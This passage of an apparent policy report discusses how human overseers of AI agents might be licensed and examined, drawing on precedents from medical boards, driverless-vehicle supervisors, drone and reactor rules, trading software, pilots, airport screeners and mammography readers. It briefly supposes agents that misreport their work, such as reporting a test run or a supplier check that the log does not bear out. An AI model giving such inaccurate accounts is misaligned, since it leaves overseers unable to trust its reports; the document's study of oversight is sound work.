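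One case against the internal medicine board is still open. In July 2026 a judge dismissed several claims by osteopathic doctors and their associations but let a monopolization claim proceed, according to *ABIM Lawsuit* (2026) by ACOI, one of the plaintiffs. That claim is about a policy that allegedly disadvantages doctors certified by osteopathic boards, so it is unlikely to settle the dispute over recertification.

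These rulings depended on how the courts defined a market. Zelle LLP's *The Seventh Circuit Affirms the American Board of Psychiatry and Neurology's Win* explains that the judges in the 2025 case doubted doctors would treat the board's program as a substitute for ordinary continuing education, because the program required more work. No court decided whether recertification protects patients. A government that gave one organization control over overseers' credentials should not expect antitrust law to correct a useless retest.

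### How often to retest overseers

ABMS says that certifiers should set the interval between tests according to how fast knowledge in the field changes. By that standard, the case for retesting is much stronger for overseers than for doctors, because AI models change within months while anatomy stays the same. An overseer who learned in January that an accounts agent invents supplier records may still be watching for that error in the spring, even though the March version no longer makes it.

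The same speed makes a fixed syllabus less useful. If an authority takes nine months to write and check its questions, and deployers update their agents every four months, each test will cover an agent at least two versions old. Medicine changes more slowly than these agents, yet the internal medicine board has attracted more than 1,000 additional volunteers to write questions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ABIM: Most internal medicine docs choosing newer certification option over 10-year exam*. Deployers could produce current questions more easily by collecting errors their own agents made last month.

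Checks that work for any agent, such as calling a supplier on a known number, would go out of date more slowly. An authority could test overseers on those once and leave the rest to short, frequent tests that the deployer updates. It could also match the questions to the job, as the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) has started to do. ABIM's *In this edition of News and Notes* announced five focused question sets in 2026, including one for cancer doctors who concentrate on breast cancer.

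Quarterly questions with immediate feedback fit this work best of the formats doctors have tried, with an extra set whenever an agent changes substantially. The evidence for that choice is weak. Research on memory supports frequent testing, but no study described here compares patients' results under quarterly and ten-year testing, and nobody has tried either on overseers. The best argument for short tests may be that they take only four hours a year, which is reasonable even for a modest benefit.

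The five-year wait would be far too long for overseers, who might work with a dozen versions of an agent before they learned whether they had passed. But a single quarter is too short for a fair decision. If an overseer catches 60% of 30 errors planted in a quarter, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 78%. If the overseer has still caught 60% after four quarters and 120 errors, the range narrows to between 51% and 69%. A deployer could therefore use each quarter's results as feedback and judge overseers on the most recent year.

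An authority should not exempt experienced overseers from retesting either, since years spent with an older agent offer little protection against a new one's mistakes. Nobody has shown that retesting makes people better at their work, so a poor result would be a stronger reason to retrain an overseer, or to give them lower-risk requests for a while, than to revoke their license.

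## How supervisors of vehicles, drones, reactors and trading software are qualified

An overseer mostly watches a machine work and intervenes when something goes wrong, whereas a doctor treats patients directly. Several occupations already involve this kind of supervision, and regulators qualify people for them in very different ways. Germany requires an engineering qualification to supervise driverless vehicles. The US government tests reactor operators on simulators, but has proposed letting drone companies decide who is fit to supervise their drones. There is little evidence about which approach works best, because some of the rules are new and the older ones cover everyone in the occupation.

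### Germany's Technical Supervisor

German law has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, provided that a person can intervene from outside. This person, called the Technical Supervisor, can deactivate a vehicle and authorize maneuvers. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), from the German parliament's research service, states that the vehicle must be able to drive in its area without constant supervision. When it reaches its limits or loses its radio connection, it must stop in the safest possible place and turn on its hazard lights. It can then suggest a way to continue. If the supervisor orders a maneuver that would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse and stay in a safe state.

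An inattentive supervisor will therefore often cause a delay rather than a crash. The overseer at the wholesale company has no such protection, because the accounts agent sends the $18,400 as soon as the overseer approves the payment.

The qualifications are in an ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). A Technical Supervisor must have:

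- a degree or a state technician's diploma in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering
- training from the manufacturer of the vehicle
- a driver's license for that class of vehicle
- a criminal and driving record that shows they are reliable

The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, submits the supervisor's records when it applies to operate in an area. The authority may approve the area only if the supervisor is qualified, and it must withdraw approval if the supervisor no longer is. The keeper must report any change of personnel immediately. The government doesn't examine supervisors or issue them a license, but these rules have the main effect of a license because an unqualified person can't do the job. The authority enforces them through the company's permit.

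The ordinance also requires the keeper to provide rooms and computer systems suitable for the work, which a license for the supervisor alone would not guarantee.

Supervisors can delegate to assistants, who need three years' experience in transport or the motor trade instead of an engineering qualification. The manufacturer must train assistants at least once a year, covering any significant changes to the vehicle, and the training must end with a practical test with simulated faults. This annual test is the part of the German system most relevant to AI agents, because it checks whether people can deal with failures of the current version. Oddly, the ordinance seems to require it only of assistants, while supervisors need to complete the manufacturer's training just once.

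As the vehicle's keeper, the company is liable for injuries and damage regardless of fault. German law presumes that an ordinary driver was at fault in an accident unless the driver shows otherwise, but it makes no such presumption about a Technical Supervisor, who is liable only for a negligent or deliberate breach of duty. The company therefore has a financial reason to choose good supervisors from among those with the right diploma.

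### Bitkom's request to let a company fill the role

Bitkom, a German association of digital companies, wants the law to allow either a company or a named person to be the Technical Supervisor. A company's employees would carry out the duties on its behalf. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (February 2026), Bitkom cites the UK's plan for a "no user in charge" operator as a model. It argues that the current rule makes large fleets inefficient and excludes capable people. It also argues that a general degree is not enough to show that someone can work safely with a particular driving system.

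The argument about degrees is a good one. An engineer who spent ten years designing gearboxes may be no better than a former bus dispatcher at judging a blocked road on a video feed. The ordinance also requires training on the specific vehicle, which implies that a degree alone is not enough.

The argument about large fleets is weaker. Suppose a company runs 1,000 vehicles around the clock and one person can look after 20. It needs 50 people on duty at all times, which takes 210 people working 40 hours a week. Finding 210 engineers would be hard, but most of the staff would not need to be engineers, because the ordinance lets assistants with the right driver's license authorize maneuvers. Bitkom overlooks these assistants when it complains that the rule demands formal degrees for operational support.

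Bitkom also offers no evidence that a company in the role would be as safe as a named person, and the change would save its members money. Germany amended the ordinance in May 2026 but kept the requirement for a natural person.

Nobody can yet tell whether the German requirement prevents accidents. The parliament's research service reported in May 2026 that companies had not introduced vehicles at this level of automation on a significant scale. Even when they do, every supervisor in Germany will be qualified, so there will be no unqualified group to compare them with. Researchers might later be able to compare German fleets with British ones, but the roads, vehicles and companies would differ too.

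### From drone pilots to drone companies

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies individual pilots under Part 107, its existing rules for small commercial drones. A pilot must pass a multiple-choice test on subjects such as airspace and weather and complete online training every two years, but does not have to pass a flight test. The pilot is responsible for the flight even when working for a company. The drone news site DroneLife notes that this made company-wide exemptions from the rules difficult, because each had to be in one person's name.

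In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, a company would need a permit for lower-risk flights or a certificate for higher-risk ones, which could involve larger drones or bigger fleets. Certificate holders would have to develop a training program and a safety management system.

An operations supervisor would be responsible for the company's overall safety, including whether its staff were properly trained. Flight coordinators would oversee the drones and intervene if necessary. NAAA, an association for agricultural aviation, reads the proposal as requiring both roles whether a company operates under a permit or a certificate. Neither role would require a pilot certificate from the FAA. In *Part 108 Explained*, the training company Pilot Institute describes this as part of a strategy to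 shift responsibility for compliance from the FAA to operators.

The government would still check these people individually for security. The Transportation Security Administration could check them against watchlists, examine their immigration status and use their fingerprints to look for a criminal record. But flight coordinators would not have to take a federal test of whether they can recognize a failing drone.

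The FAA proposed dropping the pilot certificate because the drones will mostly fly themselves. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the proposal's statement that certification "is not consistent with the envisioned UAS and operation" (UAS means unmanned aircraft system). This is a good reason not to test coordinators on flying skills they won't use, but a much weaker reason not to test them at all, because they would still have to notice problems and decide when to intervene. Germany's annual test with simulated faults shows that a regulator can require people to be tested on intervening without requiring them to qualify as engineers or pilots.

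Some industry groups and operators object that coordinators would have too little control because the proposal effectively rules out manual piloting, according to a summary of their comments by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). A coordinator would give high-level commands, such as an instruction to land, and the automated system would carry them out. That may be safer than letting someone who rarely flies take over in an emergency. But if the automated system fails, a coordinator who can only send it commands may be unable to help, however well the company has trained them.

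The proposal could eventually produce better evidence than most licensing rules have. Companies would have to record who was assigned to each flight and report flight hours, unplanned landings, losses of control, and any operation that caused more than $500 in damage. Minor incidents, unlike fatal crashes, are common enough to compare, so researchers could see which companies have more per 1,000 hours. With access to the companies' records, they could also see whether coordinators who happen to hold a Part 107 certificate do better than those who don't. That comparison would be imperfect, because careful companies might prefer to hire certified pilots.

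Part 108 is still a proposal, and the final rule could change its requirements for staff. Congress gave the FAA until December 7, 2026 to issue the final rule. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the agency missed that deadline and that the next morning the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations. The office had been reviewing it since July 10. In January the FAA had asked for more comments on which aircraft must give way, an issue that worries pilots of small planes.

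Existing drone operators want special treatment in the new system, as people in newly licensed occupations usually do. Industry groups asked the FAA for a faster "grandfathering" route for companies that already fly drones beyond the pilot's sight under exemptions. These companies have a better case than individuals who only held a job before a license existed, because they are asking the FAA to recognize their safety records, which are some evidence of performance. A small company could still have a clean record through luck.

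### Reactor operators

Operators of American nuclear power plants face the most demanding individual requirements of any group here. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses both the people who work a reactor's controls and the senior operators who direct them. Each license is for a particular plant, so an operator who moves to another plant must qualify again.

Applicants for a reactor operator's license take a written exam and an operating test, in which they respond to faults in a control-room simulator and show examiners that they know how to carry out tasks around the plant. The company that runs the plant may write the exam, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve it. A license lasts six years, during which operators take an operating test every year and a written exam at least every two years. They must also work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep the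 license active, which partly protects them from losing skills through lack of practice.

The worst accident at an American commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, happened even though all of the operators on duty had licenses of this kind. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room indicated only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Other instruments made them think there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

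The commission that President Carter appointed to investigate the accident called the operators' training "greatly deficient" and also criticized the control room and the regulator. Better training might have helped the operators question the light, but a light that showed the valve's actual position would have helped even a poorly trained operator. The wholesale company's overseer faces the same problem if the accounts agent's report that it has checked a supplier's details shows only that it tried to.

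After the accident the industry changed its training, simulators, emergency procedures and control rooms, and set up an organization to inspect plants and compare their performance. Unplanned shutdowns became much rarer over the following decades. The tougher exams may have contributed, but nobody can say how much, because every plant had to make many of the same changes in the same years.

The NRC's new Part 53 rules, written with advanced reactors in mind, reduce the government's role where operators have less to do. The version proposed in October 2024 distinguishes reactors that depend on operators to limit the effects of an accident from reactors that can do so without human action. Operators of the second kind would hold a "general license", which they would get by completing an NRC-approved company program, including an exam, without applying to the NRC individually. The company would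 decide who passed, under a program that met the NRC's requirements.

To get that concession, a developer would first have to show the NRC that the reactor's design stays safe if the operators do nothing. With AI agents, whether doing nothing is safe depends on the task. If nobody responds to the maintenance agent's request to delete 2,300 files, the files stay where they are. But if an agent stops halfway through moving a customer database, doing nothing could leave the company with two incomplete copies.

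### People who design trading software

Since January 2017, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers under government supervision, has required some people who work on trading algorithms to register as securities traders. The rule covers anyone at a member firm who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading stocks and similar securities, and anyone who supervises that work day to day. FINRA calls this registration, but it is closer to a license because it includes an exam and people may not do the work without it.

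The requirement is meant to ensure that somebody responsible for each strategy understands the rules of the market. It doesn't cover every programmer who works on the code. The exam, the Series 57, is a multiple-choice test on trading rules and practices. Studying for it can teach a developer that a certain pattern of orders is illegal manipulation, which even a skilled programmer may not know. The exam doesn't test whether the developer can find a fault in the software.

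In August 2012, before the rule existed, the brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that a technician had not copied new code to one of eight servers, and that no second person had checked. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but the firm hadn't designed those emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. An exam on trading rules would have done little to help the technician or the people who got the emails.

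The SEC penalized Knight as a firm, under a 2010 rule that requires brokers with direct market access to have controls against erroneous orders. A working limit on the total value of orders could have stopped the losses within minutes, whoever was on duty. FINRA's requirement for individuals therefore adds to an existing duty on firms.

No published study seems to have tested whether FINRA's requirement reduced trading errors or rule violations. Such a study would be difficult to do well because the rule applied to all of FINRA's member firms at once. Researchers could compare automated stock trading with automated trading in markets the rule doesn't cover, such as futures, but exchanges and regulators were changing the rules there too.

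### The 1,500-hour rule for airline pilots

Airline pilots have supervised automation for longer than almost anyone else, and software flies most of a typical flight. Regulators have still made the requirements for individual pilots stricter. In February 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Congress responded with a law that led the FAA to require a higher certificate for first officers, the second-in-command, from 2013. That certificate normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. The certificate they needed before took as little as 250 hours, although many airlines wanted more.

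The Colgan captain had about 3,400 flight hours and the first officer about 2,200, so the 1,500-hour rule would not have kept either out of the cockpit. Counting hours also doesn't show whether a pilot can recover from a stall. The National Transportation Safety Board found that when the captain was warned that the plane was about to stall, he pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. It also criticized the crew for not monitoring their airspeed and the company for its procedures.

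Hours are a crude measure, which the rule partly accommodates by letting military pilots qualify with 750 hours and graduates of approved university aviation programs with 1,000. Pilots often build up the hours they still need by teaching beginners in small planes. This gives them practice at making decisions and correcting another person's errors, but little at supervising an airliner's automation. An overseer could similarly spend 1,500 hours approving an agent's routine requests without seeing a serious error.

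After the 2009 crash, no US passenger airline had another on that scale until January 2025, when a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, D.C. But for more than four of those years, the rule had not yet taken effect, and first officers could still qualify with 250 hours.

After Colgan, the FAA also set new limits on pilots' working hours to reduce fatigue and required more realistic simulator training on stalls. Airlines improved how they collect and share data on near misses. These changes make it hard to isolate the rule's effect, fatal crashes were too rare to measure it by, and flight delays are a poor substitute.

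Supporters of the rule can reasonably reply that no single aviation safety measure has proof of this kind, and that removing one from a system that works would be reckless. That is a stronger argument for keeping an existing rule than for copying it. Someone designing a requirement for overseers has no safe system to preserve, and would need some reason to think that 1,500 hours of experience, or any other amount, would teach people to catch an agent's errors.

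### Whether regulators move from people to organizations

The proposed drone rules and the new reactor rules suggest that regulators switch from licensing individuals to approving companies as automation does more of the work, but the other cases fit this pattern poorly. The table compares each regulator's requirements for more automated work with its current or former requirements for less automated work in the same field.

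| Field | Less automated work | More automated work | Shift toward organizations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones, US | Each pilot passes an FAA test | The company gets approval and qualifies its own staff (proposed) | Yes |
| Reactors, US | The NRC licenses each operator | The company examines operators under an approved program, if the reactor is safe without them | Yes, in part |
| Road vehicles, Germany | Each driver passes a driving test | A named person needs an engineering qualification, which the authority checks through the company's permit | Mixed |
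| Securities trading, US | Each trader registers and passes an exam | So do people responsible for trading algorithms | No |
| Airlines, US | Each pilot needs a certificate | Each pilot still does, and first officers need more hours | No |

Only the drone proposal removes the individual credential. The NRC keeps a license in name but lets the company conduct the exams. Germany relies heavily on the company but requires more education of the supervisor than it has ever required of a driver. FINRA and the FAA's airline rules instead added requirements for individuals.

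Even where the pattern holds, regulators have kept the old requirement and added an easier route for a new kind of machine. Operators of conventional reactors still need individual licenses, and Part 107 would still apply to ordinary small drones.

Aviation and nuclear power require approval of both organizations and people. An airline needs an operating certificate as well as certified pilots, and a nuclear plant needs a license as well as licensed operators. Whether the government also examines individuals varies across industries, and it seems to do so mainly when safety depends on what a person does in the next few minutes. A pilot has to land the plane, whereas an advanced reactor may qualify for lighter rules only because no one has to step in to prevent an accident.

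This explanation fits the airlines, reactors and drones, but not the German vehicles, which can stop safely by themselves and still need a qualified supervisor. German lawmakers may have been cautious about a technology that nobody had used at scale. FINRA's rule doesn't fit well either, because it covers people who mostly work before the software starts trading. Politics may explain some of the remaining differences. The 1,500-hour rule followed a campaign by families of the Colgan victims, and a requirement for pilots is easier to explain to the public than a change in an airline's procedures.

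Five cases are too few to establish a general trend, and any apparent trend could come from how the cases were chosen. Someone looking for organizational approval would immediately think of Part 108, while someone looking for individual certification might choose air traffic controllers, whom the FAA still certifies individually even though software now does more of their work. A fairer test would start with a complete list of occupations that supervised automated systems in, say, 2000, which researchers would draw up before looking at how the rules had changed. They would then record how much each system did without human help, and what its supervisors needed to qualify, in 2000 and today.

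Regulators' choices are also weak evidence about what works. If every regulator had moved to approving companies, the reason might be that companies are better at judging their staff, that companies lobbied for cheaper rules, as Bitkom is doing, or that an agency didn't have enough examiners. None of the regulators in these cases has compared supervisors who had to qualify individually with a similar group who didn't.

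Under its lighter rules, the NRC lets a company examine its own operators only after someone has shown that the reactor stays safe when people fail to act. This condition is the most useful precedent for AI agents. A deployer could meet a version of it for some tasks by changing the software, for example by holding every payment to a new bank account for 24 hours and keeping deleted files for 30 days. An overseer who missed an error would then have time to correct it. Where a deployer can't make errors reversible, as when an agent publishes private data, the drone and reactor rules offer little support for letting overseers skip an individual test.

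## How to build an exam that measures oversight

An authority that wanted to test overseers individually would have to write its own exam, because no validated exam for overseers of AI agents seems to exist. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reviewed 24 publications on measuring people's skill with AI. None offered a validated test of everything that controlling an agent involves, such as limiting its permissions, recovering from its mistakes and checking its work independently.

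The nearest thing to such an exam is the SIAA Standard, a commercial test of how well people work with AI that was still in development in November 2026. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. Some of the test's tasks ask candidates to find errors planted in an AI's draft or to keep control of an agent. But its developers have tested the scoring almost entirely on simulated candidates, and have not yet compared anyone's score with their performance at work.

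### Listing what the job requires

Exam designers usually begin by observing people at work, interviewing them and studying past failures. Research on oversight is a limited substitute because, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, most experiments use artificial checking tasks. Verí summarizes interviews with 17 experienced developers that identified four kinds of oversight: setting limits before an agent starts, planning with it, monitoring it and reviewing its work afterward. An exam that only asked candidates to review finished work would leave out the first three.

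At the wholesale company, the list might include calling a supplier about changed bank details, confirming that a backup exists, and noticing when an agent reports running a test but the log contains no result. If working overseers don't recognize their job in the list, or the company's most expensive failures are missing from it, the designers need to start again.

They must then decide how much each subject counts. NASAA's *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline* (2011) sets the number of questions on each topic in an exam for American investment advisers. For example, five of the 100 questions are on economics and business information, and 15 are on types of investment.

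A change to this exam showed that such weights can matter. Rules and ethics made up 80% of it until 2010 and 50% afterward. *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers who had passed the two versions and worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who had passed the version with more on rules and ethics were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. The data covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and other financial representatives from 2007 to 2017, according to MIT Sloan's *Can ethics be taught?* (2019). The exam's content mattered most for the least experienced advisers, less at firms where misconduct was common, and little or not at all for advisers who had already committed misconduct.

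This is good evidence that the content of an exam can change what people do at work. It doesn't show what would happen without an exam. Sutherland (2020) also notes in *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least* that the study did not assess whether the extra technical questions led to better advice. Moreover, misconduct is largely a choice, whereas overseers usually miss errors by accident. Exam questions about refusing a manager's order to approve everything might therefore influence new overseers, but they probably wouldn't help anyone spot a false invoice.

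### A quiz or a sample of the work

The cheapest exam is a multiple-choice test of AI knowledge. Verí reports that scores on one such test, the 20-question GLAT on generative AI, predicted students' performance on tasks with an AI system better than the students' ratings of their own skill did. In three other studies, people's ratings of their own AI literacy barely correlated with their test scores (0.055 when pooled). A quiz is therefore much better than asking candidates how competent they are.

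Peh and colleagues point out that knowing that AI models invent facts is different from catching an invented fact under time pressure. A work sample tests that skill directly. The candidate reviews real agent logs, some with seeded errors, and approves or refuses each action.

| | Multiple-choice test | Work sample with agent logs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical task | Choose which of four events suggests payment fraud | Decide on an $18,400 payment whose log shows that the bank details changed last week |
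| What it measures | Knowledge of rules and common failures | Ability to find errors and leave correct work alone |
| What it misses | Whether the candidate would notice the problem without a question about it | Rules and failures that don't appear in the chosen logs |
| Cost | Cheap to write, take and mark | Hours to take, and experts must check every log |
| How it can fail | Candidates memorize answers | The seeded errors look artificial or are too easy |

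A short quiz could cover the rules, but the work sample should decide who passes. In other occupations, work samples are among the better predictors of job performance, although estimates vary. Performance on one task only weakly predicts performance on another, so many short logs are better than one long case. The exam would still need a few long runs to test monitoring.

Planting errors in an exam is difficult. When Peh and colleagues told an AI model to state a falsehood, it refused, and sometimes explained why, which would have revealed the trick to candidates. They now use code to insert errors after the model has replied. The size of the errors also affects how many candidates catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 29% of the smallest planted errors and 55% of the largest, so an examiner could raise the pass rate by planting larger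 errors.

The exam should include some errors that routine checks don't catch. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They missed silent defects but were still confident, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular change.

Designers must also decide whether candidates may use an AI assistant, as many overseers do at work. Peh and colleagues simulated candidates who pasted the task into an AI model and submitted its reply unchanged. Given a flawed draft and its source, the model corrected every error in all 15 runs. The chance of passing a task is *c* + (1 − *c*)*F*, where *c* is the chance of passing by copying the AI's reply and *F* is the chance that the candidate has the skill to do the task. When *c* is one half, an exam needs about three times as many tasks to measure candidates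 as precisely as when *c* is zero.

An authority should give every log to an AI model first and drop from the exam any that the model solves alone. Deployers can use the same result, because they may not need a person to look for errors that software catches reliably.

### Scoring hits and false alarms together

Suppose an exam contains 100 logged actions, half of them with a planted error, and candidates pass if they stop at least 80% of the errors. Candidate A refuses every action without reading the log, while Candidate B reads each log.

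| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors stopped, of 50 | 50 | 36 |
| Hit rate | 100% | 72% |
| Correct actions stopped, of 50 | 50 | 4 |
| False alarm rate | 100% | 8% |
| Result if only hits count | Pass | Fail |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0 | 1.9 |

The last row gives *d′*, a standard measure that combines the two rates. The formula is *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), where *z* converts a rate to its position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. A rate of 100% has no finite *z*-score, so examiners first add a half to each count and one to each total. B's rates become 36.5/51 and 4.5/51, with *z*-scores of 0.57 and −1.35, so B's *d′* is 1.92. A's two rates are identical, so A's *d′* is zero.

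A pass mark based on *d′* alone would still be a mistake. Someone who caught only half the errors and stopped 3% of correct actions would score about the same as B, but might be a dangerous choice to oversee a customer database. The formula also assumes that judgments about flawed and sound items vary equally. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) found that a version without this assumption was a valid measure for X-ray screening. It is simpler to set a minimum hit rate and a maximum false alarm rate, and use *d′* to compare candidates.

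Candidates should also have to mark the faulty line in the log, so that a lucky refusal doesn't count. *Beyond Accuracy* similarly recorded "right-reason hits", in which its AI overseers named the actual fault. Examiners should score the decision as well as the diagnosis, since the experts in *EduPanel* often recognized bad ratings without revising their own. Examiners shouldn't give credit for speed, which would favor people who approve everything unread, or for confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, the new interface made people more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

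An exam in which half the actions are wrong can also teach bad habits. In signal detection theory, the source of *d′*, an overseer should refuse an action when the evidence favors an error by more than this ratio:

(share of correct actions ÷ share of errors) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If missing an error and stopping a harmless action do equal harm, the likelihood ratio needed to justify stopping an action is 1 in an exam where half the actions are wrong, but 49 at work if 2% are wrong. A candidate who was as suspicious on the job as in the exam would stop far too many harmless actions. It would help to tell candidates how common and how harmful errors are, and to include a long stretch of mostly correct logs in the exam.

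### Setting the pass mark

In the widely used Angoff method, a panel estimates how likely a barely competent person is to get each item right. If three experienced overseers put that person's chance of catching the changed bank details at 90%, 80% and 70%, the item adds the average, 0.8, to the pass mark. If the averages for all 50 errors add up to 34, candidates must catch at least 34. The panel might use separate estimates for the correct actions to set a limit of five false alarms. Candidate B would then pass and Candidate A would fail.

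Passing a fixed share of candidates, such as the best 70%, would limit entry even if everyone were competent, which is the outcome critics of licensing fear. An Angoff panel of license holders could also limit entry by setting the pass mark too high, so the panel should include deployers and people from outside the occupation. If overseers with good records at work keep failing, the pass mark is probably wrong.

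Some errors may seem too serious for good answers elsewhere to offset. Peh and colleagues cite data from a medical school where many students with high overall marks had missed actions essential to patient safety. An overseer exam could fail anyone who approves the deletion of a database without a backup. But each rule of this kind makes a good overseer more likely to fail by chance. If a good overseer catches such errors 95% of the time and the exam contains five, 23% of good overseers will miss at least one and fail.

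### How many errors an exam needs

An exam with few errors to catch measures ability imprecisely. If a candidate catches a share *p* of *n* errors, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The table applies this formula to a candidate who catches 70%. It also shows how often a candidate who would catch 60% in the long run reaches a 70% pass mark by luck.

| Seeded errors | Caught | Margin of error | Plausible true hit rate | Chance that the weaker candidate passes |
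|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | ±20 points | 50% to 90% | 25% |
| 50 | 35 | ±13 points | 57% to 83% | 10% |
| 200 | 140 | ±6 points | 64% to 76% | Under 1% |

Retakes make short exams worse. With 20 errors and three attempts, the weaker candidate has a 58% chance of passing at least once.

Testing overseers only on real errors would take too long. If 2% of an agent's actions are wrong, an overseer has to review 10,000 actions to encounter about 200 errors, and nobody would know about many of the errors the overseer missed. At two minutes per action, an exam with 200 planted errors and 200 correct actions would take more than 13 hours, so an authority might spread it over several days or combine a shorter exam with results from work.

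### How airports test X-ray screeners

Airport screeners do similar work to overseers, since they watch a stream of mostly harmless bags for a rare dangerous one. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) sets certification rules for screeners that have applied since January 2026. New X-ray screeners must pass a theory test or interview, a practical test, and a standardized test of interpreting images. The images must vary in difficulty and cover every relevant category of prohibited item. Screeners retake the image test to recertify, and lose the right to do the work if they don't succeed within a reasonable time, normally no more than three months.

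Any institute that certifies screeners for the government must be independent of the screeners' employers and instructors, although an instructor may give the practical test under supervision. An authority that licenses overseers could copy this rule to keep deployers from grading their own staff and course sellers from grading their own students.

Software also tests screeners during ordinary work. It adds fake images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of about 1% to 4% of real bags, records whether the screener reacts, and gives immediate feedback. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*).

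They first examined reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in performance. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a rough comparison. Decisions that affect someone's job call for at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 projections, and ideally 0.9, which took an average of 481. In the last six months of the study, no screener saw enough projections to reach 0.9.

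Buser and colleagues then compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose hit rate on projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected images. The projections therefore help identify the better screeners but overstate how many real threats they catch. An earlier study found a moderate correlation between hit rates on projected images and covert test results in one set of data and none in another.

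The evidence on training is less direct. Routine computer training considerably improves screeners' scores on image tests, and their hit rates on projected images rose over the four years. But Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of that rise came from better skills rather than from seeing the same images again. Selection may help too. CASRA (2020), a Swiss research center that develops screening tests, reports that screeners hired with its aptitude test did better at work than those who had not taken it, but airports that use the test may also differ in other ways, such as how they train people.

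The airport's system could not measure false alarms, because screeners also reject bags for reasons such as oversized liquids and the system recorded only total rejections. A screener who sent half of all bags for a manual search might have looked excellent. A deployer can avoid this by having experts confirm that a sample of an agent's actions is correct, and then counting how many of those actions the overseer stops.

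### Test sets and reading volumes in mammography

Breast screening finds only about 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women in rich countries, so judging a reader from clinical records can take several years, according to *Look how far we have come*. Test sets are faster. *Personal and Network Dynamics in Performance of Knowledge Workers* describes an Australian set of 60 cases, 20 with confirmed cancer and 40 that were still clear two years later. Readers mark the location of any cancer and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

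If readers rate how suspicious each case looks, examiners can calculate the chance that a reader rates a random cancer case higher than a random healthy one. A reader who calls everything cancer scores 50%, the same as guessing. Overseers could rate each of an agent's actions in the same way.

Test scores are related to clinical results, but the link can be weak. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual’s PERFORMS data?*, compared 447 British readers' scores with their clinical results over three years. Readers who were good at finding cancers in practice scored higher than those who were poor both at finding cancers and at clearing healthy women. But judging by the published statistics, differences between the groups explained only about 4% of the variation in scores. A clinic could use such a test to decide who needs help,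 but it would be a poor basis for ending someone's career.

A smaller study, *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, compared 41 readers' test scores with changes in their cancer detection around the time they first took a test set. Detection rose more among readers who caught more cancers in the test (correlation 0.69) and less among those who were better at clearing healthy cases (−0.53), so some of the improvement may have come from readers being more willing to suspect cancer.

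Mammography programs also set minimum reading volumes. The UK has traditionally expected 5,000 cases a year, while the US requires 960 every two years. At 10 cancers per 1,000 cases, the British minimum includes about 50 cancers a year and the American one about five. Clerkin, Brennan and colleagues (*Radiography advanced practitioners' clinical background*, 2023) tested 22 British practitioners and found that the share of cancers they caught on a test set varied significantly with how many cases they read. The sample was small, and a test set cannot show how well volume predicts accuracy in the clinic.

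Requiring overseers to complete a minimum number of approvals, such as 5,000, would be a bad rule because the easiest way to meet it is to approve without reading. Requiring them to review a minimum number of seeded errors, with feedback after each, would give them practice without rewarding haste.

### Checking that scores predict the work

Before an overseer exam barred anyone from the job, its designers would need to measure its predictive validity, the correlation between scores and later performance. They could give the exam to several hundred working overseers, withhold the scores from managers, and plant errors in the agent work those overseers review over the next six months to see how many each person catches. The group must include low scorers, because a study of only those who passed can't show whether those who failed would have done worse.

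Even a perfect exam would not correlate perfectly with performance at work, because luck affects both measurements. If the exam and the workplace measure each have a reliability of 0.7, the highest expected correlation is √(0.7 × 0.7), or 0.7. An observed correlation of 0.35 would then suggest a true one of about 0.5. The designers should check hits and false alarms separately, in case people pass the exam by being suspicious rather than skilled.

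### Replacing items as agents change

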